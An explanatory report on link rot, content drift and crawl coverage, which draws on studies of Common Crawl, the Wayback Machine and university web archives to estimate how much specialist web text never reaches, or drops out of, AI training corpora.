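# Link rot and the loss of specialist sources from AI training data

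## How web pages become training text and how they are lost

Link rot is the failure of web addresses that once worked. For example, a link in a court judgment or an encyclopedia article may no longer load. Content drift is harder to notice because the address still works but shows different content. Researchers have measured both for more than twenty years.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns most of what it knows from web pages. Its developers collect these pages into a body of text called a training corpus, and they get many of them from crawls. A crawl is an automated download of many web pages by a program called a crawler, and the word also refers to the stored copies. If a page went offline last year but a crawler copied it in 2019, developers can still train on the copy. If it went offline before any crawler copied it, later models will probably never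 learn from it. The number of dead links therefore doesn't measure how much training text has been lost.

Two questions remain. How much expert writing never enters training corpora, or drops out of them? And how does the loss affect later models' knowledge and how confidently they answer when they lack the relevant knowledge?

Specialist sources are pages or documents written by or for people with expert knowledge of a narrow subject. They contain much of the long tail, the very many facts that each appear in only a few documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes rare diseases, local statutes and old craft techniques in the long tail. But specialist sources can also contain widely repeated facts. Hundreds of other documents repeat the facts in a standard physics textbook, so a corpus could lose the book and still contain those facts.

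### Getting found

Suppose a retired engineer puts up a dozen web pages about a punched-card sorter he serviced in the 1960s. He lists the belt tensions, the faults he saw most often and how he fixed them, none of which anyone else has written down, and he adds a scanned service manual as a PDF.

Most websites are small, like his. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the domains in an August 2026 crawl by how well other sites link to them. The two least-linked groups, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, accounted for 99% of domains and 70.5% of the pages with usable text. A typical site in these groups had between 9 and 28 pages in the crawl.

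For most developers outside the largest companies, the most important crawl is run by Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which includes interviews with the organization's director and main crawl engineer, reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (word fragments) used to train GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, cited by Common Crawl, found that 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of its data. The July 2026 release contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.5 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), and 603 million of the page addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

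The crawl is large, but it is a sample. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the crawler does not generally archive whole websites. It discovers pages by following links and by reading sitemaps, which are lists of addresses that a site may publish. So somebody has to link to the engineer's pages first, and the link can't be marked "nofollow", a tag that the crawler honors and that many forums attach to every outgoing link to discourage spam. If his site is mentioned only on such a forum, the crawler may never find it.

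Discovery only adds the address to a database, which held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. The crawler fetches two or three billion a month, and it chooses them largely by harmonic centrality, a score for how close a domain is to all the others. A domain that links directly to the engineer's site adds 1 to the site's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain whose shortest path to the site is d links long adds 1/d. The crawler is more likely to include domains with higher scores, and it fetches more of their pages. Baack reports that it also raises the priority of new addresses and of those it hasn't fetched for a while, which helps the engineer somewhat.

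### Live but never copied

Some pages disappear before any crawler copies them. Nobody can count these pages directly, but the overlap between repeated crawls can be used to estimate how much each crawl misses. Between 2013 and 2021, the German Academic Web project crawled the sites of about 150 German universities roughly twice a year, stopping each time at about 100 million records. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) assumed that each crawl captures a share c of the addresses it could reach, and that a share α of those addresses survives each year. The share of one crawl's addresses that turn up again t years later should then be c × α^t. They fitted that curve to the fifteen crawls and got c = 0.46 and α = 0.73. By this estimate, each crawl captured a little under half of the addresses it could reach, and about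 27% of addresses disappeared each year.

Those numbers allow a rough calculation. With a crawl every six months, a page that the crawler misses has about an 85% chance (the square root of 0.73) of still being there next time. Summed over all later crawls, the chance that the crawler gets the page at least once is 0.46 / (1 − 0.85 × 0.54), which also comes to about 85%. Roughly one page in seven would disappear without a copy. I would expect the true share to be higher

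The formula treats every page as equally likely to be picked, but real crawlers return more often to well-linked pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) fitted a similar model to Common Crawl's releases from 2020 to 2025. About 40% of domains appeared in every release, and the rest appeared in only some. The engineer's site would almost certainly be in the second group.

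*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) estimates how many good pages Common Crawl had in its database of addresses but did not fetch. A page counts as good if an automatic filter would probably keep it for training. For one early 2024 crawl, the estimate is 58 million pages. Half of them were on hosts where the crawler had fetched less than a fifth of the known addresses. A disproportionate share were on national and regional news sites and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages on a host resemble the fetched ones, which nobody has checked. Ostendorff works for Common Crawl, so the criticism comes from inside the organization.

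Common Crawl collects the HTML of pages and rarely takes PDFs or images, so even a crawl that finds the engineer's site will probably miss his scanned manual. The crawler also cuts off any part of a page beyond 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025).

### robots.txt and paywalls

A site owner can also turn crawlers away. The usual means is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website that states which crawlers may fetch which pages. A well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. The engineer's file might look like this:

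```
User-agent: CCBot
Crawl-delay: 2
Disallow: /drawings/
```

The first line names the crawler the rules apply to, which here is Common Crawl's CCBot. The second asks it to wait two seconds between pages, and the third bars it from the folder of drawings. If the third line were "Disallow: /", the file would bar CCBot from the whole site. The rules name only CCBot, so other crawlers could ignore them. Compliance is voluntary for all crawlers, though Common Crawl does comply. The New York Times and other publishers now block it, and Facebook did so long before the dispute over AI training began.

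The person who writes a site's robots.txt file is often not the person who wrote its pages. If an engineer publishes his notes on a free hosting service that blocks AI crawlers for all its customers, the notes are left out of the training data whether or not he would have minded their use.

When an article is behind a paywall, the crawler may well fetch the address but get only a login form or an opening paragraph. The crawl's index then lists the address as a successful capture, even though the full article is missing. Anyone who checks coverage by looking up addresses will therefore overcount the articles captured.

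### From stored copy to corpus

If the crawler does fetch the engineer's pages, Common Crawl stores their raw HTML in large archive files and publishes a second set of files with the plain text. A developer who builds a corpus usually starts by extracting the main text and discarding menus, advertisements and other surrounding material. Many pages are lost at this step. Visokay and colleagues found that 58% of 194.9 billion captures since 2019 yielded at least 500 characters of text.

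Developers then filter the crawled text and discard most of it. According to Baack, they often keep a single language, most commonly English, drop pages that contain words from a blocklist, and apply simple rules to each line, such as keeping only lines that end with a punctuation mark. That last rule would keep the paragraphs in the engineer's notes but delete his table of belt tensions, because rows of figures don't end in full stops.

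Many developers then run a classifier, a small program trained to score how closely a page resembles a reference set chosen for quality. For Pile-CC, a widely reused filtered version of Common Crawl, the reference set was the text of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. The developers set the threshold to get the corpus down to the size they wanted. A page about card sorters passes if its text is similar enough to pages that Reddit users upvoted before April 2020. Nobody judges whether the page is correct or whether it is the only one of its kind.

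Classifiers also score the same pages differently. Ostendorff ran ten of them on the same crawl. One, from the open DCLM project, gave English hosts a median score of 0.0005 and non-English hosts 0.29, while Nvidia's gave English hosts 0.49 and non-English hosts 0.37. The same notes in German could therefore pass a filter based on the DCLM classifier and fail one based on Nvidia's.

Finally, developers remove duplicate pages, and often pages that are merely very similar. If a hobbyist has mirrored the engineer's site, one copy should remain, so the facts stay in the training data but appear there less often.

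Some material is removed because publishers send Common Crawl legal demands to leave it out, and Common Crawl publishes a registry of these demands. A demand can change what Common Crawl collects and distributes from then on, but it doesn't affect copies that developers have already downloaded.

### After the page dies

Suppose the engineer dies, nobody pays for the hosting, and the site goes offline in 2021. Every link to it stops working. But if a 2019 crawl captured his pages, they are still in the 2019 files, and Common Crawl keeps its old files online. In 2026, Visokay and colleagues sampled pages from all 71 crawls published since January 2019. Anyone who downloaded the 2019 crawl and kept it also still has his pages.

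Each developer chooses which crawls to combine, so the copy helps only if that crawl is among them. That choice matters more for old reference pages than for news, because Common Crawl's crawler fetches pages that rarely change less and less often, to save capacity for new ones (Common Crawl, 2026). The engineer finished his notes years ago and never changed them, so they might be in crawls from 2017 and 2019 but in none since, even while the site was up. A corpus built only from recent crawls would miss them.

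Content drift can be worse than a dead link. If a gambling company buys the engineer's lapsed domain, the old address works again, a link checker reports no problem, and the next crawl collects casino advertising instead of the engineer's pages.

Readers looking for a lost page usually turn to the Wayback Machine, a public web archive run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. A web archive stores dated copies of pages for later reading, and this one holds over a trillion pages. The Internet Archive's *Want to help preserve the web?* (2025) describes the archive's purpose as keeping references intact for future research, whereas Common Crawl set out to give researchers and small companies the kind of bulk data that only large search engines used to have.

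The Internet Archive also selects pages differently. It runs its own broad crawls, which can be slow. One lasted from January 2015 to July 2016, according to *How the Internet Archive Decides What to Archive*, a page by Archivarix, a firm that restores websites from archives. Since 2013 anyone has also been able to save individual pages by hand, so one card sorter enthusiast could save the engineer's notes in an afternoon. Still, Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said on the Internet Archive's blog that however carefully his team plans a crawl, it always misses material it should have included.

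For training, the most important difference between the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl is how people access the pages. A reader of the Wayback Machine enters an address, picks a date and sees the page. Common Crawl distributes files of many thousands of pages each, which are convenient for processing billions of pages but awkward for reading a single one. A historian who knows a page's address can still find it if it survives only in the Wayback Machine, but it is not in the files from which most open corpora start.

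Companies may hold further copies that no outsider can see. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and by 2023 leading companies had largely stopped describing their training data, citing competitive reasons. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) notes that researchers could once trace a model's gender and racial biases to its training text, but that the size and secrecy of today's corpora make this harder. The engineer's notes might be in a company's private crawl from 2018 and have been used to train every model it has built since. Because outsiders can't check such crawls, published measurements of loss describe the open crawls and archives, and can only suggest what is missing from the largest laboratories' data.

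## Return visits to old links

To measure link rot, researchers take a list of addresses that once worked, request each one again and count the failures. The results depend heavily on the list. Addresses from an old crawl, from newspaper articles and from a registry of research archives lead to very different pages, and the share that no longer works ranges from about a fifth to about two thirds.

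The best-known figure for link rot comes from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew just under a million pages from Common Crawl, about 91,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023, and requested them again in October and early November 2023. A quarter of the pages were dead, 16% because the page had gone from a site that still worked and 9% because the whole domain had stopped working. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were dead.

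Pew took its 2023 pages from a spring crawl, and 8% of them were gone by the autumn. Yet 62% of the 2013 pages lasted the decade, whereas fewer than a fifth would have if pages had kept disappearing at that pace. A crawl picks up many pages that last only weeks or months along with more durable ones, so losses slow once the short-lived pages are gone.

Pew also followed the links on live pages, and the result depends heavily on whether links or pages are counted. On news sites, 5% of links were dead, but 23% of pages had at least one dead link, because the typical page carried 20 links to other sites. On Wikipedia, 11% of reference links were dead, and 54% of articles had at least one dead reference link.

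### Home pages and deep links

*Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Old Dominion University, working with the Internet Archive, sampled addresses from the Wayback Machine's index. The index has 1.75 trillion lines, one for each capture. The team took every 6,000th line, removed images and scripts, thinned out giant domains such as Yahoo and Twitter, and added home pages to fill out the sparse early years. The final list had 27.3 million addresses that the archive had first captured between 1996 and 2021.

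The team requested all of the links again in 2023, and only 35.3% still led to a working page, according to *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), a blog post by the same university's Web Science and Digital Libraries group.

The share of Old Dominion's addresses that still worked is less than half of Pew's 75%, and the greater age of the Old Dominion sample explains only part of the gap. Among its addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021, close to Pew's period, about 40% still worked. Part of the rest comes from definitions, since Old Dominion counted refusals and connection timeouts as dead links and Pew didn't. The samples also differ, because Pew's came from Common Crawl, which favors well-connected domains, while Old Dominion deliberately limited addresses from the biggest ones. And 11% of the Old Dominion addresses had never returned a normal page to the archive's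 crawler, so some of them may never have worked.

To measure how long pages last, the team counted from a page's first successful capture to the first failed capture after its last success. This gave lifespans for 7.4 million dead addresses. The team left out addresses that the archive had captured only once or had never captured successfully.

The team's reports give two figures for the typical lifespan of a URL, 2.3 years and 2 years. A poster by Garg, Alam and colleagues, also titled *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, includes both. The 2.3 is the median of the observed lifespans. The 2 is a half-life estimated with the Kaplan-Meier method, which comes from medical statistics and handles studies that end while some subjects are still alive. It calculates the chance of surviving several periods by multiplying together the value of 1 − d/n for each period, where d is the number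 of deaths and n is the number of subjects still under observation.

Suppose a researcher follows ten pages. Two disappear in the first year, so 80% survive it. Four others are only a year old when the study ends, so they drop out of the calculation while still online. Of the four that remain, one disappears in the second year, so 75% of those survive it. The estimated chance of lasting two years is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A researcher who looked only at the three pages that disappeared would conclude that a typical page lasts less than a year.

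The Old Dominion team ran the Kaplan-Meier method on dead pages only. With no surviving pages in the data, the curve shows the share of pages that lasted longer than a given time, and its halfway point is the ordinary median. The half-life should therefore equal the median, and after rounding it does. Home pages have a median of 8.8 years and a half-life of 9, and pages deeper inside a site have a median of 1.3 years and a half-life of 1. So the figure to use is 2.3 years, the median life of pages that had died by 2023 and that the archive had captured more than once.

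The median covers only dead pages that were captured more than once. As an estimate for all pages, it is too low because it leaves out living pages, and too high because it leaves out pages with a single capture, many of which probably vanished quickly. The dates are also imprecise because half of the addresses had seven captures or fewer, so a page may have been dead for years before the crawler returned.

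The same method makes newer pages look more fragile than they may be. Garg and colleagues report half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and 6 months to 3 years for those from 2003 to 2021. But a page first archived in 2018 and dead by 2023 can't have lasted much more than five years, and pages from 2018 that will last twenty years aren't in the data.

The gap in lifespan between home pages and deep links (addresses of particular pages inside a site) is too large to be a product of the method. Nearly half of the dead home pages had lasted more than a decade, compared with 4% of the dead deep links. The median lifespan for deep links is less certain. The poster gives 1.3 years in its table but reports elsewhere that half of them lasted 6.6 months or less, so about a year is a fair estimate.

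For specialist knowledge, links to pages deep within a site matter more than links to its home page. The retired engineer's home page might contain his name and a list of machines, while the belt tensions are two clicks further in. A survey that tested only home pages would count his site as working long after he or a redesign had removed the belt tensions.

### Links that journalists and scholars chose

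Most pages in a crawl only ever mattered to their owners. Links in articles are a more selective sample, because a writer thought each linked page was worth a reader's time.

In *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021) started with nearly 2.3 million outgoing links in New York Times articles published between 1996 and mid-2019. They tested the 72% that were deep links and found that a quarter were dead. The share of dead links rose steadily with age, from 6% in 2018 articles to 43% in 2008 articles and 72% in 1998 articles.

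Reviewers also compared 4,500 of the pages whose links still worked with the articles that cited them, which neither Pew nor Old Dominion attempted. In 13% of cases, the page no longer held what the journalist had cited. One 2008 article linked to a New York City Council member's page, and the same address now shows his successor. Almost all of this drift came from owners updating their own pages, and new owners had taken over the domain in only about 1% of the drifted cases. If a quarter of links are dead and 13% of the rest have drifted, about 35% no longer lead to the cited material. The reviewers looked only at links from the last eleven years, so the true share is probably higher.

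Scholarly literature has the same problem. In *Scholarly Context Not Found*, Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) extracted over a million web references from 3.5 million science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012. They kept links to resources such as project sites, blogs and software, and left out links to other journal articles, which have permanent identifiers. One article in five suffered from reference rot, their term for link rot and content drift combined. Among articles that cited such pages, the figure was seven in ten. These figures reflect gaps in web archives as well as dead links, because the team also checked whether an archive held a copy from within 14 days of the article's publication.

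Two years later, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, returned to the same references to measure drift. For about 30% of them, they found archived copies that reliably showed the page as it was when the article came out. They compared the text of those copies with the live pages, and more than three quarters had changed. The 13% found at the New York Times is lower largely because its reviewers checked only whether the relevant information was still there. Jones and colleagues compared whole texts, so a page could count as changed even if it still contained the fact the scholar had cited.

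### Whether specialist pages die sooner

None of these studies sorted pages by their authors' expertise, so the type of site has to stand in for it. On that evidence, specialist pages last longer than ordinary ones when an institution maintains them, but lose most of that advantage when one person or a small community does.

The best evidence for longer-lived pages comes from *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (Holzmann, Nejdl and Anand, 2016), which used the Internet Archive's records to trace more than 20 million pages on popular German sites from 1996 to 2013. Of the pages that died in that period, about 55% had lasted less than a year. The share was under 40% for university sites and 73% for shopping sites. The sample contains only sites that were popular in 2014, so the results apply to large universities and not to hobbyists' sites.

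In the New York Times study, by contrast, deep links to .gov and .edu addresses died more often than others. Zittrain and colleagues suggest that governments and universities keep their domains forever but rebuild the sites underneath, which breaks the old addresses. Both results can be true because the typical shopping page in a crawl is a product listing that disappears when the product does, and journalists rarely link to those. University pages may therefore last longer than the average web page, but not longer than the average page that a newspaper cites.

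*The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* tested 4,387 web addresses cited in the digital library journal between 1995 and 2004. The addresses had a half-life of 10 years, compared with 4 years in an earlier study of two computing magazines. Links to personal homepages were among the most likely to fail.

*Beyond "[at]"* (2026) surveyed 17,712 computer scientists' homepages and found 8.8% of them inaccessible. Of the reachable homepages, 26% redirected, and more than a third of those redirects no longer led to a page about the scholar. These failed redirects account for about 8.6% of all the homepages, so counting only inaccessible pages would have missed about half of the loss.

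Research repositories, where universities and scholarly fields store papers, theses and data, ought to be the safest sites of all, since they exist for long-term storage. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, compiled a list of 3,751 European repositories from two current registries and a 2006 snapshot of a third. They found that 824 (22%) were dead. For 751 of these, or 20% of the whole list, the domain name no longer existed. The comparable figure for domains in the Old Dominion sample is 30% to 36%, depending on which Old Dominion report is used.

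Repositories last longer than ordinary sites, though by less than one might hope. A third of the repositories devoted to a single discipline had died, compared with a fifth of those run by an institution.

Macgregor and Davidson put the rate of loss at 1.07% a year, which is almost certainly too low for any individual repository. Their formula assumes that all 3,751 repositories were running at the start of a 23-year period, but the 2006 registry listed only 301 in Europe. Most of the others opened later and had fewer years to fail.

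The paper identifies 12,040 scholarly works that cite material in dead repositories. Of the 10,375 that could be dated, 2,801 (27%) cited a repository that had died before the work was published. The paper gives this share as 37%, apparently because it divides by the number of works published before the repository died.

### What the status code hides

All of these studies rely on the status code, a three-digit number that a web server sends with every reply. A code of 200 means success, 404 means the server can't find the page, and 403 means it refuses access. But when the Library of Congress (2022) checked 217 addresses from one of its collections, it found the codes "frequently misleading". A 200 may come from a new owner's site, and a page that returns 404 may be online at a different address.

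The studies also disagree about which replies count as a death:

| Study | Server refuses access (403) | Deep link redirects to the site's home page | Error page with code 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Web Science and Digital Libraries group | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Zittrain and colleagues | Dead | Dead | Alive |

Error pages that return a success code, known as soft 404s, make every figure in the table too low. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) measured the undercount by requesting, in October 2026, 4,795 addresses cited in a 2023 collection of expert-checked answers. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% were dead. Including responses that had a success code but contained an error message, an unrelated page or a parked domain raised the figure to 16.0%.

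A language model did most of the sorting and tended to flag too many pages, so the second figure may be a little high. Still, it implies about a quarter of the dead links were soft, close to the 29% a 2004 study found. If the same share held for Pew's sample, its 25% figure would rise to roughly a third.

Blocking, by contrast, can inflate the count of dead links. Many sites now block automated programs, and a test program can't always tell a blocked page from a missing one. In Zhang's test, 25.7% of the cited addresses refused the program. Counting these as dead, as Old Dominion and the New York Times study did, would have given a figure of 37.5% instead of 11.8% for the same list on the same day. Refusals were probably rarer when the earlier studies ran, but nobody knows by how much. When Zhang tried again with a full browser, 43.5% of the blocked pages across the whole study returned a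 success code.

Counts of dead links also overstate how much text is lost, because some pages have only moved to another address. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (Klein and Nelson, 2009) cites an early study in which between 23% and 53% of the links in computer science papers had failed. After searching for the missing pages, partly by hand, the researchers reduced the share they couldn't find to 3%. Macgregor and Davidson use the term "zombies" for the dead European repositories that had reopened on a new domain without forwarding the old addresses.

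A working redirect is weak evidence that the original page survives. More than half of the Old Dominion addresses counted as alive worked only after a redirect. Many of these redirects were harmless, such as a switch to a secure version of the same address. Others led to login pages or online pharmacies, and 489 of the addresses led to a copy of the Rick Astley music video used in a long-running prank.

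### Where the samples come from

Even if all of these errors were corrected, the Pew and Old Dominion figures would not measure how much text has been lost from training data, because of where the two teams got their addresses.

Pew took its pages from Common Crawl, so the roughly 250,000 dead pages it counted are all in Common Crawl's files. Developers can still train on the stored copies, though these may be incomplete. Pew didn't look for surviving copies, as a critic noted on DSHR's Blog, but the Internet Archive has since checked the same addresses in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026). The Old Dominion addresses came from the Wayback Machine's own index, and the archive had received a normal page at least once for 89% of them. Both studies measure what readers lose when they click old links. Neither can count pages that no crawler ever fetched, because both took their addresses from crawl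 records.

The lists also contain too few short-lived pages, which are the most likely to vanish without a copy. If a crawler passes twice a year, a page that stays up for one month has about a one-in-six chance of being online during a crawl. If each crawl copies a little under half of the pages it could reach, as the German Academic Web estimate suggests, the chance of a copy falls to about 8%. A page that stays up for ten years is almost certain to be copied at some point, if the crawler picks pages evenly.

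Samples that start from citations or registries avoid part of this problem, because a scholar can link to a page that no crawler has visited. Jones and colleagues searched 19 web archives for their 1,059,742 scholarly references and found no copies for 151,888 of them, or 14%. Some of those pages may still have been online, so this isn't a count of lost pages, but it shows that uncopied pages are common even among those that scholars cite. The engineer's notes would also be missing from this sample, unless a paper had cited them.

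The repository study comes closest to a count of sites that disappeared without a copy. The Wayback Machine had at least one snapshot of 680 of the 824 dead repositories and none of the other 144. The 680 may overstate what survives, because Macgregor and Davidson looked for snapshots of each repository's website, not of the papers in it, and an archive can hold a repository's front page without any of its documents.

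## Audits of web archives and open crawls

In April 2026 the Internet Archive published a recheck of Pew's link rot study. Pew shared its list of 5.4 million addresses, which covers general web pages, news sites, government sites and Wikipedia references, and the Archive's researchers looked up each one in the Wayback Machine. About a quarter of the pages were dead, much as Pew had reported, but the Wayback Machine had copies of most of them. Only about one address in ten was both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine.

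The Archive has a label for each of the four possible outcomes:

| | Copy in the Wayback Machine | No copy |
|---|---|---|
| Page still online | Preserved, 56% | Endangered, 18% |
| Page dead | Rescued, 16% | Vanished, 10% |

By these figures, the Wayback Machine had 76% of the pages still online but only 62% of the dead ones. Crawlers have little time to find a page that disappears within months, which probably explains part of the gap.

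Older pages did much worse. Of the general web pages that Pew drew from 2013, 38% were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of, coincidentally, also 38% of those dead pages. This means that about 15% of all the 2013 pages were dead but archived there, and about 23% were dead with no copy there. The body of the Archive's post gives the 15% as a share of the whole 2013 sample, but the summary at the top mistakenly describes it as a share of the dead pages, which would mean that the Wayback Machine had missed 85% of them.

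The Wayback Machine seems to have saved almost all the dead pages from 2021 to 2023, but the Archive had recently begun loading files into it from Common Crawl, Pew's own source. For those years, the researchers were often finding the same copies that Pew had sampled. Alam and Graham call this "data contamination" in *Lost, but Preserved*, an earlier workshop paper on the recheck. Readers benefit from having these copies, but the recent years can't show how many pages the Archive's own crawlers would have caught. They also inflate the average for the general sample, in which the Wayback Machine had about half of the dead pages. The 38% for 2013 is a better guide to how much the Archive's crawlers catch.

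The 23% from 2013 that are missing from both the live web and the Wayback Machine are still in Common Crawl's old files.

The 2013 figure also shows how little the two collections overlap. The Wayback Machine had only 38% of the dead pages that Common Crawl had captured. Its share is probably lower still among dead pages that Common Crawl missed, because both crawlers find pages by following links and are likely to miss pages that few sites link to.

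Pages that journalists link to survive much better. The researchers couldn't get the links from the New York Times study, so they collected 88,000 outgoing links from the newspaper's 2013 articles. About 40% of the links were dead, but the Wayback Machine had 96% of the addresses, and only about 2% had vanished. They warn that they took the articles from the Wayback Machine, and that links on archived pages are more likely than others to be archived.

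### How much one crawl catches

The recheck could test only addresses that somebody had already listed. To estimate how many pages a crawl misses, Paris and colleagues adapted a method biologists use to count fish. A biologist nets 100 fish from a lake, marks them and returns them. If a tenth of the next catch is marked, the first 100 were about a tenth of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 1,000. Two crawls of the same websites serve as the two catches, and the addresses found in both correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

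Crawls are hard to compare because web pages disappear between them. If only a third of last year's addresses appear in this year's crawl, the crawler may have missed the others or they may no longer exist. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by comparing several pairs of crawls taken at different intervals, but not from a single pair.

In the model from the first section, where c is a crawl's coverage and α is the yearly survival rate, the expected overlap after t years is

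g(t) = c × α^t

Suppose a group of university sites has 1,000 pages, each crawl catches 46% of them, and 73% survive each year. The first crawl catches 460 pages. A year later, 336 of those still exist and the second crawl catches 155 of them, an overlap of 33.6% with the first crawl. After two years, 245 of the 460 are left, a third crawl catches 113 of them, and the overlap is 24.5%.

A researcher can estimate a crawl's coverage from the two overlaps alone. Dividing 24.5% by 33.6% gives a yearly survival rate of 0.73. Dividing 33.6% by 0.73 removes the effect of one year's losses and gives 46%, the expected overlap between two crawls run at the same moment. If each crawl picks pages at random, that overlap equals the coverage.

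Real overlaps are noisier, so Paris and colleagues compared every pair among their fifteen crawls and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the overlap. The line accounted for 95% of the variation. At about 100 million records per crawl, a coverage of 46% implies roughly 217 million reachable addresses at any one time. When they fitted each crawl separately, estimated coverage rose between 2013 and 2021, which may have been because the crawls became more efficient or because the universities had fewer reachable pages.

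The estimate also depends on the assumption that each crawl picks pages at random. The German Academic Web's crawler always starts from the same university domains and works outward, so it probably returns to some pages more often than chance would predict, which makes the overlaps between crawls too large. Paris and colleagues use departures from the fitted line to detect this kind of bias, but a bias of the same size in every pair of crawls raises the whole line and leaves no departures. The fit then overestimates coverage, so the true figure could be below 46%.

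In a follow-up with different coauthors, Paris and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by adding a permanent core, a share κ of the addresses that never die and that every crawl catches. The formula becomes

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

The German Academic Web has an estimated core of 6%. For everything else, the estimated coverage is 51% and the estimated survival rate is 0.62. Adding the core to the covered part of the rest gives 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51, or about 54% of reachable addresses per crawl. The core and coverage estimates are only precise enough to put this figure at about half.

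The follow-up analyzed Common Crawl by domain instead of by page. About 40% of domains appear in every release. Each release catches roughly 78% of the other domains within the crawler's reach, although two ways of fitting the model give somewhat different figures. A domain counts as caught if the crawler fetches a single page from it, so coverage of each site could still be very thin.

Ostendorff measured crawl depth for 5.7 million hosts in an early 2024 release as the share of each host's known addresses that the crawler had fetched. He compared this with the share of the fetched pages that a quality filter kept. The correlation was −0.08, so the crawler did not go deeper into sites with better text. About 6.5% of hosts, those with little coverage and a high share of good pages, accounted for 62% of the estimated 58 million unfetched good pages. Hosts under the .uk domain were 6% of the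 total but accounted for 23% of the missing pages. Five other releases from 2021 to 2024 also showed no connection between depth and quality.

Common Crawl could probably recover many of these pages without crawling more. In Ostendorff's simulations, a crawler that fetched three pages from every host, then fetched more only from hosts where those three scored well, collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as one that treated all hosts alike. The filter's scores are only a guess at which pages help a model, and the crawler would miss good pages deeper in a host whose first three scored badly.

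### What a focused archive holds

If a broad crawl captures only a small part of most university sites, a crawl of university sites alone should contain text that the broad one lacks. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RefinedGAW* by turning the German Academic Web's archive into a text corpus.

The corpus draws on 26 crawls from October 2012 to June 2025, which contain almost two billion captures of web pages and PDFs. Most of these were repeats, because the crawler copied the same pages every six months. Extracting the text, dropping documents of 300 characters or fewer and removing exact duplicates left 122 million documents with 314 billion tokens. PDFs are 9% of the documents and 27% of the tokens. The corpus includes research papers as well as the teaching materials, project pages and administrative documents that collections of published articles leave out.

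A search for near-duplicates then compared the German documents with three other corpora. FineWeb2 and FinePDFs are filtered collections of web pages and PDFs from Common Crawl, and German Commons gathers openly licensed text from many sources. For 88% of the German documents, the search found no near-duplicate in any of the three.

The search splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and looks for documents that share many of them. If s is the share of distinct runs that two documents have in common, the chance that the search flags the pair is 1 − (1 − s^8)^14. This is 92% for documents that share 80% of their runs and 5% for documents that share half. Because so many documents in the other corpora are only partly similar, the search flags many pairs that are not real duplicates. In a check of inexact matches with FineWeb2, a third of the pairs shared less than 80% of their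 runs. These false matches make the 88% more likely to be too low than too high, though the search can also miss some true matches.

The 88% of these documents with no match in FineWeb2 include both pages that Common Crawl never fetched and pages that FineWeb2's developers removed when they filtered Common Crawl's German pages. A lecture handout that Common Crawl copied, for example, counts as having no match if the filter rejected it. Comparing the corpus with Common Crawl's unfiltered files would separate the two groups, but Idahl and colleagues did not do this. Either way, the handout is missing from the training text of a model trained on FineWeb2.

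In the second comparison, which covers academic writing, Idahl and colleagues had a small language model label each document by subject, audience and purpose. The German part of RefinedGAW has 104.8 billion tokens, of which 87.6 billion are in documents labeled as academic research. FineWeb2 and FinePDFs together have 516 billion German tokens, of which 64.9 billion are academic. RefinedGAW therefore has 35% more German academic text than the other two combined, although they are almost five times its size. Only 1% of RefinedGAW's German web pages were mostly marketing, compared with 35% in FineWeb2.

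The size of this lead depends on what counts as German. FineWeb2 kept only pages that a language classifier labeled German with a confidence score of at least 0.82, whereas Idahl and colleagues counted every document for which German was the best guess. When they required a score of only 0.5, their web pages had 26.1 billion tokens labeled as academic or scientific, slightly fewer than FineWeb2's 27.4 billion. The PDF figures changed much less, but the text-extraction software flagged severe repetition in files that account for 48% of the PDF tokens, so some of that total may be repeated text.

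Ten domains supply 36% of the web page tokens. The archive of about 150 institutions' sites appears to hold roughly as much German academic text as the two large corpora, and most of its documents seem to be missing from them. Idahl and colleagues did not train a model, so it is unknown how much the additional text would improve one.

### Downloading a corpus again

Idahl and colleagues have the text of all 122 million documents but have not published it. European copyright law allows researchers to mine web text under certain exceptions, but it is much less clear whether they may share the resulting corpus. The team therefore released an index of each document's address, labels and capture dates, plus a program that downloads the pages again. Rebuilding a corpus from a list of addresses is called rehydration, and it fails for any page whose address no longer works.

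On August 3, 2026, the team tried it on 10,000 web page records and 10,000 PDF records. Half of each sample came from the tenth of the corpus that scored highest for quality, and the team weighted the results to represent the whole index.

| Result of the attempt | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 36% | 40% |
| Page missing | 25% | 22% |
| robots.txt bars the program | 21% | 19% |
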